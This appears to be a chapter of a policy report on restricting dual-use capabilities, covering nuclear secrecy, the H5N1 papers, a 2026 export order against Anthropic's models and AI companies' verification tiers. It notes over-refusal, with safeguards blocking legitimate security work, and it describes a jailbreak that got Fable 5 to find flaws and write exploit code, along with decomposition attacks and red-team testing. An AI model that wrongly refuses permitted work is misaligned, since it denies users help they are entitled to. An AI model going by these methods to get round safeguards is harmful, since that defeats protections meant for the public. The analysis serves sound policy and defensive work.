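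Cyberattacks require no special purchase comparable to a DNA order. An attacker needs a computer and an internet connection, which billions of people have for ordinary reasons, and can copy a finished attack tool as easily as instructions. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face involved no dangerous ingredient that a supplier could have refused to sell. Rules against this kind of misuse have to target publication, access or use instead.

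## When is outright prevention the better rule?

Outright prevention works better than friction and detection when the expected harm far exceeds the benefit of legitimate use and those who impose the ban can enforce it. These conditions seldom occur together because information is easy to copy.

### Nuclear secrecy

The United States has applied prevention most strictly to nuclear weapons. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* aimed to improve public welfare through atomic energy, but put this second to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". It created a category of secret information called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the 1954 version of the law covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to generate energy.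 Information leaves the category only if the government removes it.

Most secrets are secret because an official classified them, but Restricted Data is "born classified", as the encyclopaedia article *Restricted Data* explains. The rule can therefore cover an idea that a private citizen works out at home. The 1946 Act allowed the death penalty for people who passed on such data to injure the United States.

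It is hard to tell how much this secrecy achieved. The Soviet Union had spies in the wartime bomb project and tested a weapon in 1949. The Act cut Britain off from American data, but Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Few countries have followed, probably more because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to produce than because of secrecy. Congress relaxed the rule in 1954, once the civilian benefits had grown, and let private companies see some Restricted Data so that they could build power reactors.

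The government tried to enforce the rule against the press in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Judge Warren (1979) recounts temporarily barring publication on 9 March at the government's request. A preliminary injunction followed. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* reported Warren's reasoning that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe press freedom, but one against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

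The injunction was weak because other people could reach the same conclusions. In a statement reprinted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, scientists argued that many competent colleagues, in America or abroad, could probably work out the basic idea from public documents. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction because "the secret is out", according to the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's second opinion in the case (1979). After other newspapers published the information, the government gave up, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. The court could restrain one magazine, but not everyone else able to do the same research, who could now learn from the lawsuit that there was something to find.

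For ordinary science, the United States chose the opposite rule. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities. President Reagan responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which made it national policy to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If an agency thinks national security requires control, it is supposed to classify the work, preferably before funding it, which leaves little room between secrecy and open publication.

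### The H5N1 dispute

The lack of a middle option became a problem in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people.

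The US government had helped to fund the work but hadn't classified it, so it could do little more than ask for restraint. In December 2011 its biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Opponents of the cuts replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. Both sides could be right, because the same list of mutations would help a surveillance laboratory and someone trying to start a pandemic.

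In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication after a delay, partly because nobody had a workable way to send the details only to people who needed them. The American board reversed its advice in March after seeing revised papers and new information. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers had come out in full by the end of June.

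The Dutch government had a stronger legal tool. It treated sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal as an export of dual-use technology, which required a licence under European Union rules. Fouchier objected that the rules exempt basic scientific research, but he applied anyway. The government granted the licence in late April. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence.

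A licence requirement can amount to prevention if officials refuse the licence. In this case, the requirement added only paperwork and a short delay. No known attack has drawn on either paper, but that is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because pandemic attacks of any kind are rare.

### Releasing data only to vetted researchers

Biologists have since built the middle option that was missing in 2012. A Microsoft-led study of AI-designed proteins that evaded DNA screening, published in *Science* in October 2025, used this option. DNA suppliers needed the details to test their screening software, but the same details could help someone evade it.

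The team published the main findings and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Applicants explain who they are, where they work and what they want to do with the data. Experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they use and share the material. The plan also allows IBBIS to release data that stops being dangerous.

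This arrangement denies the data to most people while keeping much of its value, because relatively few laboratories and companies need it. It still depends on the reviewers' judgement, and one careless recipient could leak a file permanently. A committee that can read a few hundred applications also could not review applications for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

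On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from foreign nationals.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem on a call with the White House about something else. Officials encouraged Jassy to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day, 12 June, the government demanded that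 Anthropic fix the problem or withdraw the models within 90 minutes.

The formal letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, although the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the legal definition of "foreign person" leaves out lawful residents.

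Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, including the Americans the ban was supposed to protect. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that many companies build a model into their own software, so a request may come from a program that serves staff of several nationalities. A ban on one group of people requires a way to tell who belongs to it.

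#### The government's reasons

According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued that the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the problem seriously. Someone close to Anthropic denied this, saying the government gave no details in its first call and the company never refused to fix the jailbreak.

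Officials may also have had an older worry. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites one anonymous source who said officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan add that the company had added about 50 organisations to its list of Mythos users after the government approved an earlier list. According to a Washington Post report they cite, one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when officials asked.

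Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". But S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler confirmed other departments had not given the order the formal review they would give export licence applications.

#### The objections

Two days after the order, 54 security professionals, later joined by others to make more than 80, published an open letter asking the government to lift it. They argued that any good coding assistant has to be able to recognise insecure code, and that several other models already could. Removing the best tool would therefore hurt defenders while attackers used other models (Poireault, 2026, *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*).

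Anthropic tested the claim about other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but others reached the same conclusion. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Fox Business, by contrast, reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of Mythos. The experts' argument is strong against an order based on the published details of the jailbreak,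 but it does not cover the suspected Chinese access to Mythos, which outsiders could not assess.

Lawyers disagreed about whether the government had the power to do this. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework plausible on its face. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Fable's users had only remote access. A customer with employees in Canada sued but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*), so the lawsuit did not resolve the question.

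In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what evidence and criteria the department had used. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. This second question concerns marginal risk, and a ban on a single model is hard to justify without an answer to it.

#### The staged return

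On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list included more than 100 companies and agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. This makes some sense, because officials could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

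The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) of Reuters add that Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement.

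Anthropic also trained a new classifier that, in more than 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported. The company admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government had thus given up prevention in return for more friction and detection, and honest programmers bore part of the burden.

The ban also gave customers a reason to look elsewhere. Lawfare describes a Japanese AI laboratory that advertised its model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Palantir, an American defence contractor, encouraged customers worldwide to use open-weight models to control their own fate. If many do, a ban meant to keep a capability under American control will have moved users to models that no government can switch off.

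### Comparing the costs

A rough calculation shows when a ban does more good than harm. Let H be the expected yearly harm from misuse without controls, and B the yearly benefit of legitimate use, in the same units. The percentages here are invented.

Suppose that prevention stops 99% of the harm but also ends all legitimate use. Friction with detection stops only 90% of the harm, but costs honest users just 5% of the benefit. The total costs are

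prevention: 0.01H + B

friction with detection: 0.10H + 0.05B

Prevention has a lower total loss than friction with detection when 0.09H > 0.95B, that is, when H is more than about 10.6 times B. Having no controls has a loss of H, which is the lowest of the three if H is less than about 0.06B. Between those two points, friction with detection has the lowest loss.

Bomb designs could plausibly pass the test for prevention, because the possible harm is enormous and hardly any civilians need them. Preventing access to a general-purpose AI model is much harder to justify. The order against Fable was about hacking, but it also took away the model's help with everything else, so B included the loss of that help.

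The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If u is the share of harm that gets past a ban and v the share that gets past friction and detection, prevention wins when

H / B > 0.95 / (v − u)

| Assumption changed | Prevention wins if H exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 10.6B |
| The ban lets through 5% of the harm | 19B |
| The ban lets through 10% or more | never |
| Friction and detection stop only 22% of the harm | 1.2B |
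| 80% of the harm would happen anyway through other sources | 53B |
| Under friction, a permanent leak has a 5% chance of happening each year | 3.6B |

A ban is less attractive when it is poorly enforced, because honest people obey it while some misusers get around it. A ban that prevents no more harm than friction does, and burdens honest people more, is never the better choice. The *Progressive* injunction came close to being such a ban once other newspapers could print the same material.

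Determined misusers can shift the result toward prevention. The 22% comes from the earlier example in which two very persistent people would do most of the damage. If a ban could stop them and friction could not, prevention would be worthwhile even when H is only slightly larger than B. But people who can defeat friction may also defeat a ban, in which case u rises with v.

The threshold depends on what substitutes misusers and honest users have. If misusers can do 80% of the harm with other tools, either rule can affect only the remaining 20%, and the threshold becomes five times as high. If honest users can also replace 80% of what they lose, the threshold returns to 10.6B, although the ban then does little good or harm. Other models could evidently replace the Fable capability in Amazon's report, but they were a poorer replacement for a customer who had chosen Fable because it was better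 at other work.

**Irreversibility** favours prevention because published information can't be recalled. The last row of the table covers ten years. Under friction, each year has a 5% chance of ending in a leak that makes all later controls useless, after which the full harm H occurs every year. On average, about two of the ten years come after a leak. Those years account for most of the harm under friction and lower the threshold to 3.6B. The calculation assumes that a ban never leads to such a leak, which is probably optimistic given the history of nuclear secrets.

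Publishing the H5N1 papers was irreversible in this sense, and so is releasing a model's weights. By contrast, Anthropic switched off Fable within hours of the letter. A shutdown can't undo earlier misuse, but it can quickly stop further misuse, which weakens the case for banning a hosted model before there is good evidence of harm.

A temporary ban may be reasonable while investigators check whether a serious report is true, even if a permanent one would not be. Fable was unavailable for about 19 days, or 5% of a year, so on these invented numbers its users lost about as much as they would from a year of friction. This estimate excludes the lasting damage to customers' trust, which a published procedure and more than 90 minutes' notice might have reduced.

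Vetted release narrows the range in which complete prevention makes sense. Suppose it lets through 3% of the harm and preserves 60% of the benefit, for a total loss of 0.03H + 0.4B. It is then better than friction with detection when H exceeds 5B, and better than complete prevention until H exceeds 30B. These figures might suit a dataset that a few hundred laboratories want. With Fable, most of the benefit came from ordinary users whom nobody could vet individually, so a list of approved organisations would have preserved much less than 60% of it.

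## How do AI companies apply friction and detection to hosted models?

A company that hosts a model can use several safeguards, so that if a harmful request gets past one, another may still stop it. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI listed four for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026: safety training, automated monitoring, trusted access and enforcement.

To see what each safeguard can do, suppose that a defender and a criminal both send a hosted model a link to a published flaw in some web software and ask for a working exploit. The defender wants to check that a patch works on their own servers, and the criminal wants to break into servers that haven't been patched.

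### One request, several layers

The model itself may refuse a harmful request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives stealing credentials as an example of what GPT-5.3-Codex should refuse. A request for an exploit is harder to classify, because it may come from someone testing a patch, which is routine work.

A classifier checks the text separately from the model. OpenAI says its systems can block a request, slow it down or pass it to another model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 passes requests for exploits and penetration testing to the company's Opus models. Neither the model's training nor the classifier can distinguish between two people who send the same words.

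Logging lets the company look at a user's behaviour over time, though it doesn't stop anyone by itself. A defender will probably ask about one set of servers and then stop, while a criminal may go on to ask for a list of vulnerable targets. Anthropic made 30-day retention of all traffic mandatory for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Automated systems flag suspicious activity in such records, and staff can then review it.

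After a review, the company can restrict or close the account. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI at first limited whole accounts rather than single requests. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, affected developers could regain access to the model by joining the company's verification programme, and OpenAI planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases. An account-level check can consider patterns across requests, but a false alarm makes an honest user lose access to the whole model rather than one answer.

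Verified access can help the defender get past some of these obstacles. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares answers to a request much like the one in this example. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write the exploit and offered safer help, such as a tool that checks whether the software is out of date. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and the instructions but refused to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, wrote a program to do that and used it to break into a test server.

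### Judging the request or the person

Bayes' rule shows why the wording of a request can't settle what the user intends:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | criminal) / P(evidence | defender)

If criminals and defenders are equally likely to send a particular request, the fraction equals 1 and the company learns nothing from it. Suppose that one criminal asks for an exploit for every 100 defenders who do. An identity check that 10% of criminals and 80% of defenders pass would change the odds to one in 800 among those who pass. But it would also shut out 20 of the 100 defenders, so about 96% of the people it kept out would be honest. (These numbers are invented.)

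Wybitul, who favours verifying users, argues that refusing ambiguous requests from unverified users would hinder *decomposition attacks*, in which someone splits a harmful question into innocent-looking parts and asks them one at a time. When it is unclear whether a topic is sensitive, the system could answer but keep more detailed logs.

Wybitul argues that verification can't leave honest users worse off if a company requires it only for requests it would otherwise refuse, since they can still accept the refusal. This is right as long as the company doesn't start refusing more requests once it has a verification programme. Wybitul accepts that verification would be a real burden if it were required for questions that models already answer.

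Linder and colleagues judge the request instead, and deliberately ignore what the user says about their purpose. They rate each request on five scales:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out;
- how much harm the attack could do;
- how much expertise the task demands;
- how much the answer would help a defender;
- how often honest users ask for such a thing.

Linder and colleagues compare two requests for ways to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco Meraki network device. They rate the Windows request as common, easy and fairly low in risk, and the Cisco request as rarer, harder and riskier, although standard classifications of hacking techniques treat the two alike. A company could therefore answer the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one without knowing who had asked. Under their strictest sample policy, it would refuse both,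 because neither does much for defence.

This method can make refusals more consistent, but it rates each request alone, so it is vulnerable to decomposition attacks, in which attackers divide their work into requests that look harmless. Linder and colleagues cite the example of GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The researchers had human experts assign the ratings, and the experts sometimes disagreed. A company would still need to build a system that could rate requests automatically.

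Each approach needs part of the other. Wybitul's system has to classify content to determine when to ask for a credential, while Linder and colleagues suggest adding verified tiers to their system in the future. Anthropic and OpenAI already combine the two by using verification to assign each user a tier, then checking whether that tier allows the content of a request.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

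Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards, as were the 5.1 versions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The Cyber Verification Program, which gives approved users access to Mythos, therefore controls how much of the model's ability a customer can use. The program also loosens the cybersecurity safeguards on recent Opus and Sonnet models.

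In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
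| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

A defender testing a patch might need only Defense Access, which covers confirming that a flaw is real. Someone who develops exploits for a living would need Red Team Access.

Individuals prove their identity with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Higher tiers require more evidence.

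For Red Team Access, a penetration testing firm can qualify with one strong credential in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for a flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without one must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also supply public information about its services and a recent client reference, contract or test report. A company's in-house team must show that the company runs a serious security programme and that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

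Specialized Access is for the few teams that test systems that whole societies depend on, such as those that transfer money between banks. Applicants must show that they have permission to test such systems and explain what Red Team Access stops them from doing. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

Each tier also has security requirements, because verification would achieve little if a criminal could steal an approved account. Organisations with Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at sign-in) and replace their API keys, the passwords that let programs use the model, every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they must use a sign-in method that fake websites can't capture and stop using long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. If an organisation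 exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

Some uses remain forbidden at every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices;
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic;
- damage in the physical world;
- extortion;
- interference in elections;
- any request with stated malicious intent.

The last rule departs from Linder and colleagues' advice to ignore stated intent, but it is reasonable because honest people rarely have a reason to claim bad intentions. It will catch only criminals who are careless enough to state their intentions.

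Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients prompt the model directly. Without these limits, one approved firm could give unvetted people access to the capability.

Anthropic normally keeps participants' data, and it requires that people be able to review automated alerts. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't yet support such review, so its customers can join only if they have an exemption from data retention.

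An organisation can fail to qualify for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. Anthropic considers whether the organisation's government could compel it to hand over access and whether someone might divert the capability elsewhere. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks Anthropic's policies.

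### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, along with GPT-5.3-Codex. Individuals could verify their identity to reduce interruptions, and companies could request access for whole teams. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work.

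In April OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of the company's verification programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions, for customers in the highest tiers. In May OpenAI gave defenders of critical infrastructure a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, and it released the full version in June, according to its *Daybreak* (2026). Daybreak, the company's set of cybersecurity products, now includes the verification programme.

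OpenAI's current Daybreak tiers date from August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced them days after it delayed another model, Astra, because Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and reduces refusals on some general models. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for cybersecurity.

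OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much of the restriction comes from the model's training. The company tested how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
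| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removed the system-level guardrails around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused almost every request in this test. OpenAI therefore trained a separate model that would comply. The test included only advanced requests, so it doesn't show how much Daybreak Blue helps with ordinary defensive work.

By the end of November, the tiers had become more complicated. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some earlier models, but leaves the standard safeguards in place on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Users need Red for reduced refusals on those two models, and a further approval on top of Red for GPT-6 Cyber. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they need a paid plan and a physical security key for signing in.

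### A narrow start and a broad one

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. The first participants included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that about 40 organisations were getting access to Mythos Preview a week later, when OpenAI announced its expansion to thousands of people. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers."

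Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for a wide release. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that Glasswing was meant to give the organisations behind the world's most critical software time to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. CyberScoop reports that by early June the model had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). The 10,000 figure counts flaws found, whether or not they have been repaired, and an attacker can exploit a flaw until the people running the software install a fix.

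OpenAI also expected attackers to catch up. In February it predicted that many capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and concluded that as many defenders as possible should have good tools first.

Whether a narrow or wide release protects people better depends on where the flaws are. If they are in a browser or operating system that billions of people use, a few large companies can fix them for everyone, so a narrow release achieves much of the benefit with less risk. But a narrow release leaves out a hospital's staff, who need help with flaws in software the hospital wrote for itself. Both kinds of flaw are common, which is a reason to start with a narrow release and widen access quickly.

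The two companies also differed less than Matin's remark suggests. OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model at the time, only to vetted organisations and researchers. Their positions have since partly reversed. An independent bug hunter with a paid Claude plan can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 through Defense Access, but can't normally get reduced refusals on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models. However, Defense Access excludes writing attack tools, so the bug hunter may still be unable to do some of their work.

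Anthropic has added a way for customers to benefit from Mythos without direct access to the model. In August it began using Mythos 5 in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask the scanner for an exploit. This is a sensible compromise for companies that mainly want their code repaired. A criminal with a stolen codebase could still use the list of flaws, but would have to work out how to exploit them.

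### Access for biologists

Anthropic has a similar arrangement for biology. According to The Decoder, in June 2026 it planned to let selected researchers use Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity ones. The plan became the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Approved scientists use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research. For everyone else, Fable still passes questions about biological research and development to Opus models.

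Approval in one field doesn't carry over to another. A security team with Red Team Access is still subject to the biology safeguards, and a virologist in the life sciences programme can't use it to write exploits. This separation limits the damage one bad or careless user can do.

Access for biologists has opened more slowly. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it had enrolled only the first participants in the life sciences programme, and Mythos was available only to a set of US organisations. By November the company had expanded the programme and was inviting applications from organisations that do biomedical research.

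Biology warrants more caution than cybersecurity. A penetration test is legitimate because the system's owner agrees to it and bears much of the loss if it goes wrong. No one can give that consent for an experiment that might start an epidemic, so a reviewer has to consider the laboratory's safety and the purpose of the research, which are harder to confirm than a contract between two companies.

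### The burden on honest users

Wrongful blocks are the most common complaint. Axios reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can block legitimate work. According to Forrester, when Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it estimated that the system would send questions to another model in under 5% of sessions. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for research at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that the company was being deliberately conservative and that this could affect some legitimate security work.

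Both companies say they are making their safeguards more precise. Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interruptions per coding session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, partly because it now let the model look for vulnerabilities. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that the company describes as equally strong. These are large improvements, but the figures come from the company and don't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistaken. Both companies also warn that approved users may still have legitimate requests refused.

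Delay matters most in an emergency. Two days is quick for a decision on an application, but too slow for a team whose requests are refused while it is responding to an attack, as happened at Hugging Face. Teams therefore have to get approval in advance, and small organisations are the least likely to plan that far ahead. For most corporate customers, approval also doesn't automatically turn on the looser safeguards. An administrator first has to assign them to the right people, and on OpenAI's platform a user may have to turn them on for each request.

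OpenAI's own mistakes have added to the burden. After finding a technical error in its verification process, it removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue users affected. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. Its support staff can't overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, so an honest applicant has little way to correct a mistake.

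Users also give up privacy. They hand over identity documents and, in most cases, let the provider keep records of sensitive work, such as descriptions of flaws in their own systems. Forrester warns that safety monitoring is now closely linked to possible government access. Wybitul similarly acknowledges that linking real names to requests makes surveillance and leaks more harmful.

Anthropic's response is a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will store the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. By default, the customer rather than Anthropic will carry out any human review. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and plans to introduce it in phases. The system should make the programme acceptable to banks and hospitals that can't let outsiders read their records. But it may weaken detection if the customer is the one misusing the model,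 or if the customer's reviewers are friends of the employee they are checking. It is for businesses, so it will not help freelance researchers.

Small and foreign applicants are at a further disadvantage. Anthropic requires a testing firm to have been in business for a year unless it has one of the stronger credentials, so a skilled tester whose firm is six months old and lacks those credentials can't qualify. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic can refuse its less restricted models to a hospital in a country whose government might seize the technology, even though the hospital may need to defend itself as much as an American one does. Wybitul suggests that providers work with regional authorities and review such cases by hand. This would be fairer but take more staff time.

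These decisions also affect competition. Axios described the two companies as kingmakers, because a security firm without access may be unable to match what its rivals can find. It also reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Because the companies sell the access they restrict, they have an incentive to admit paying customers, but also to favour large ones.

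OpenAI says that it doesn't want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and aims for clear, objective criteria that computers can increasingly apply. But it also considers each applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which calls for judgement and probably favours well-known firms. Anthropic opens Defense Access to individuals and offers $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. But credits don't help people who fail verification, who can either accept the refusals or turn to an open-weight model.

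## How much do safeguards on hosted models hinder misuse in practice?

Companies and governments ask people to try to break the safeguards on hosted models. In published tests of this kind, experts have needed hours of work to get past the safeguards on the best-defended models, while those on weaker models have failed within minutes. The evidence on detection comes mostly from AI companies' own reports about users they have caught. Those reports include serious misuse, but the companies often noticed it late, and some of the people they banned returned within days.

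### Measuring the added time

The uplift model described earlier needs a figure for E(r), the time it takes to get r answers past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues explain how a company could obtain it:

1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Paid testers, known as a *red team*, try to get the model to answer. They can reword requests, split them up and start with the easiest.
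3. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards.
4. The company plots each tester's hours against the number of requests fulfilled, then combines the curves and extends them.

How a tester's time is spread across answers matters as well as the total. A tester who spends 40 hours on the first answer and one minute on each of the next 50 has probably found a universal jailbreak that others could reuse. A tester who needs 48 minutes for every answer takes about as long overall but has no such jailbreak to share.

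Testers also need a reason to try hard. In this design, contractors earn a bonus for getting more requests answered, and outsiders in a bounty programme earn money only if they succeed. None of the contractors owns shares in the company, because a shareholder might want the model to pass.

Account bans need a separate test. If the company kept banning its testers, they would spend less time looking for weaknesses and the results would be erratic. So in the main test, the company tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A second team sets the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust it for illegal methods that the team can't use.

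Suppose a tester gets 20 answers in 30 hours and would have lost four accounts along the way. If the company assumes that replacing each account takes 10 hours, it records a total of 70 hours. But if a criminal can buy a replacement in six minutes, the true total is 30.4 hours.

During the test, the company updates its safeguards after every three successful requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first. If it updated them only daily, a tester with a new jailbreak could finish the whole list before the next update, while a novice can use only a few answers a day.

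### What testers have found

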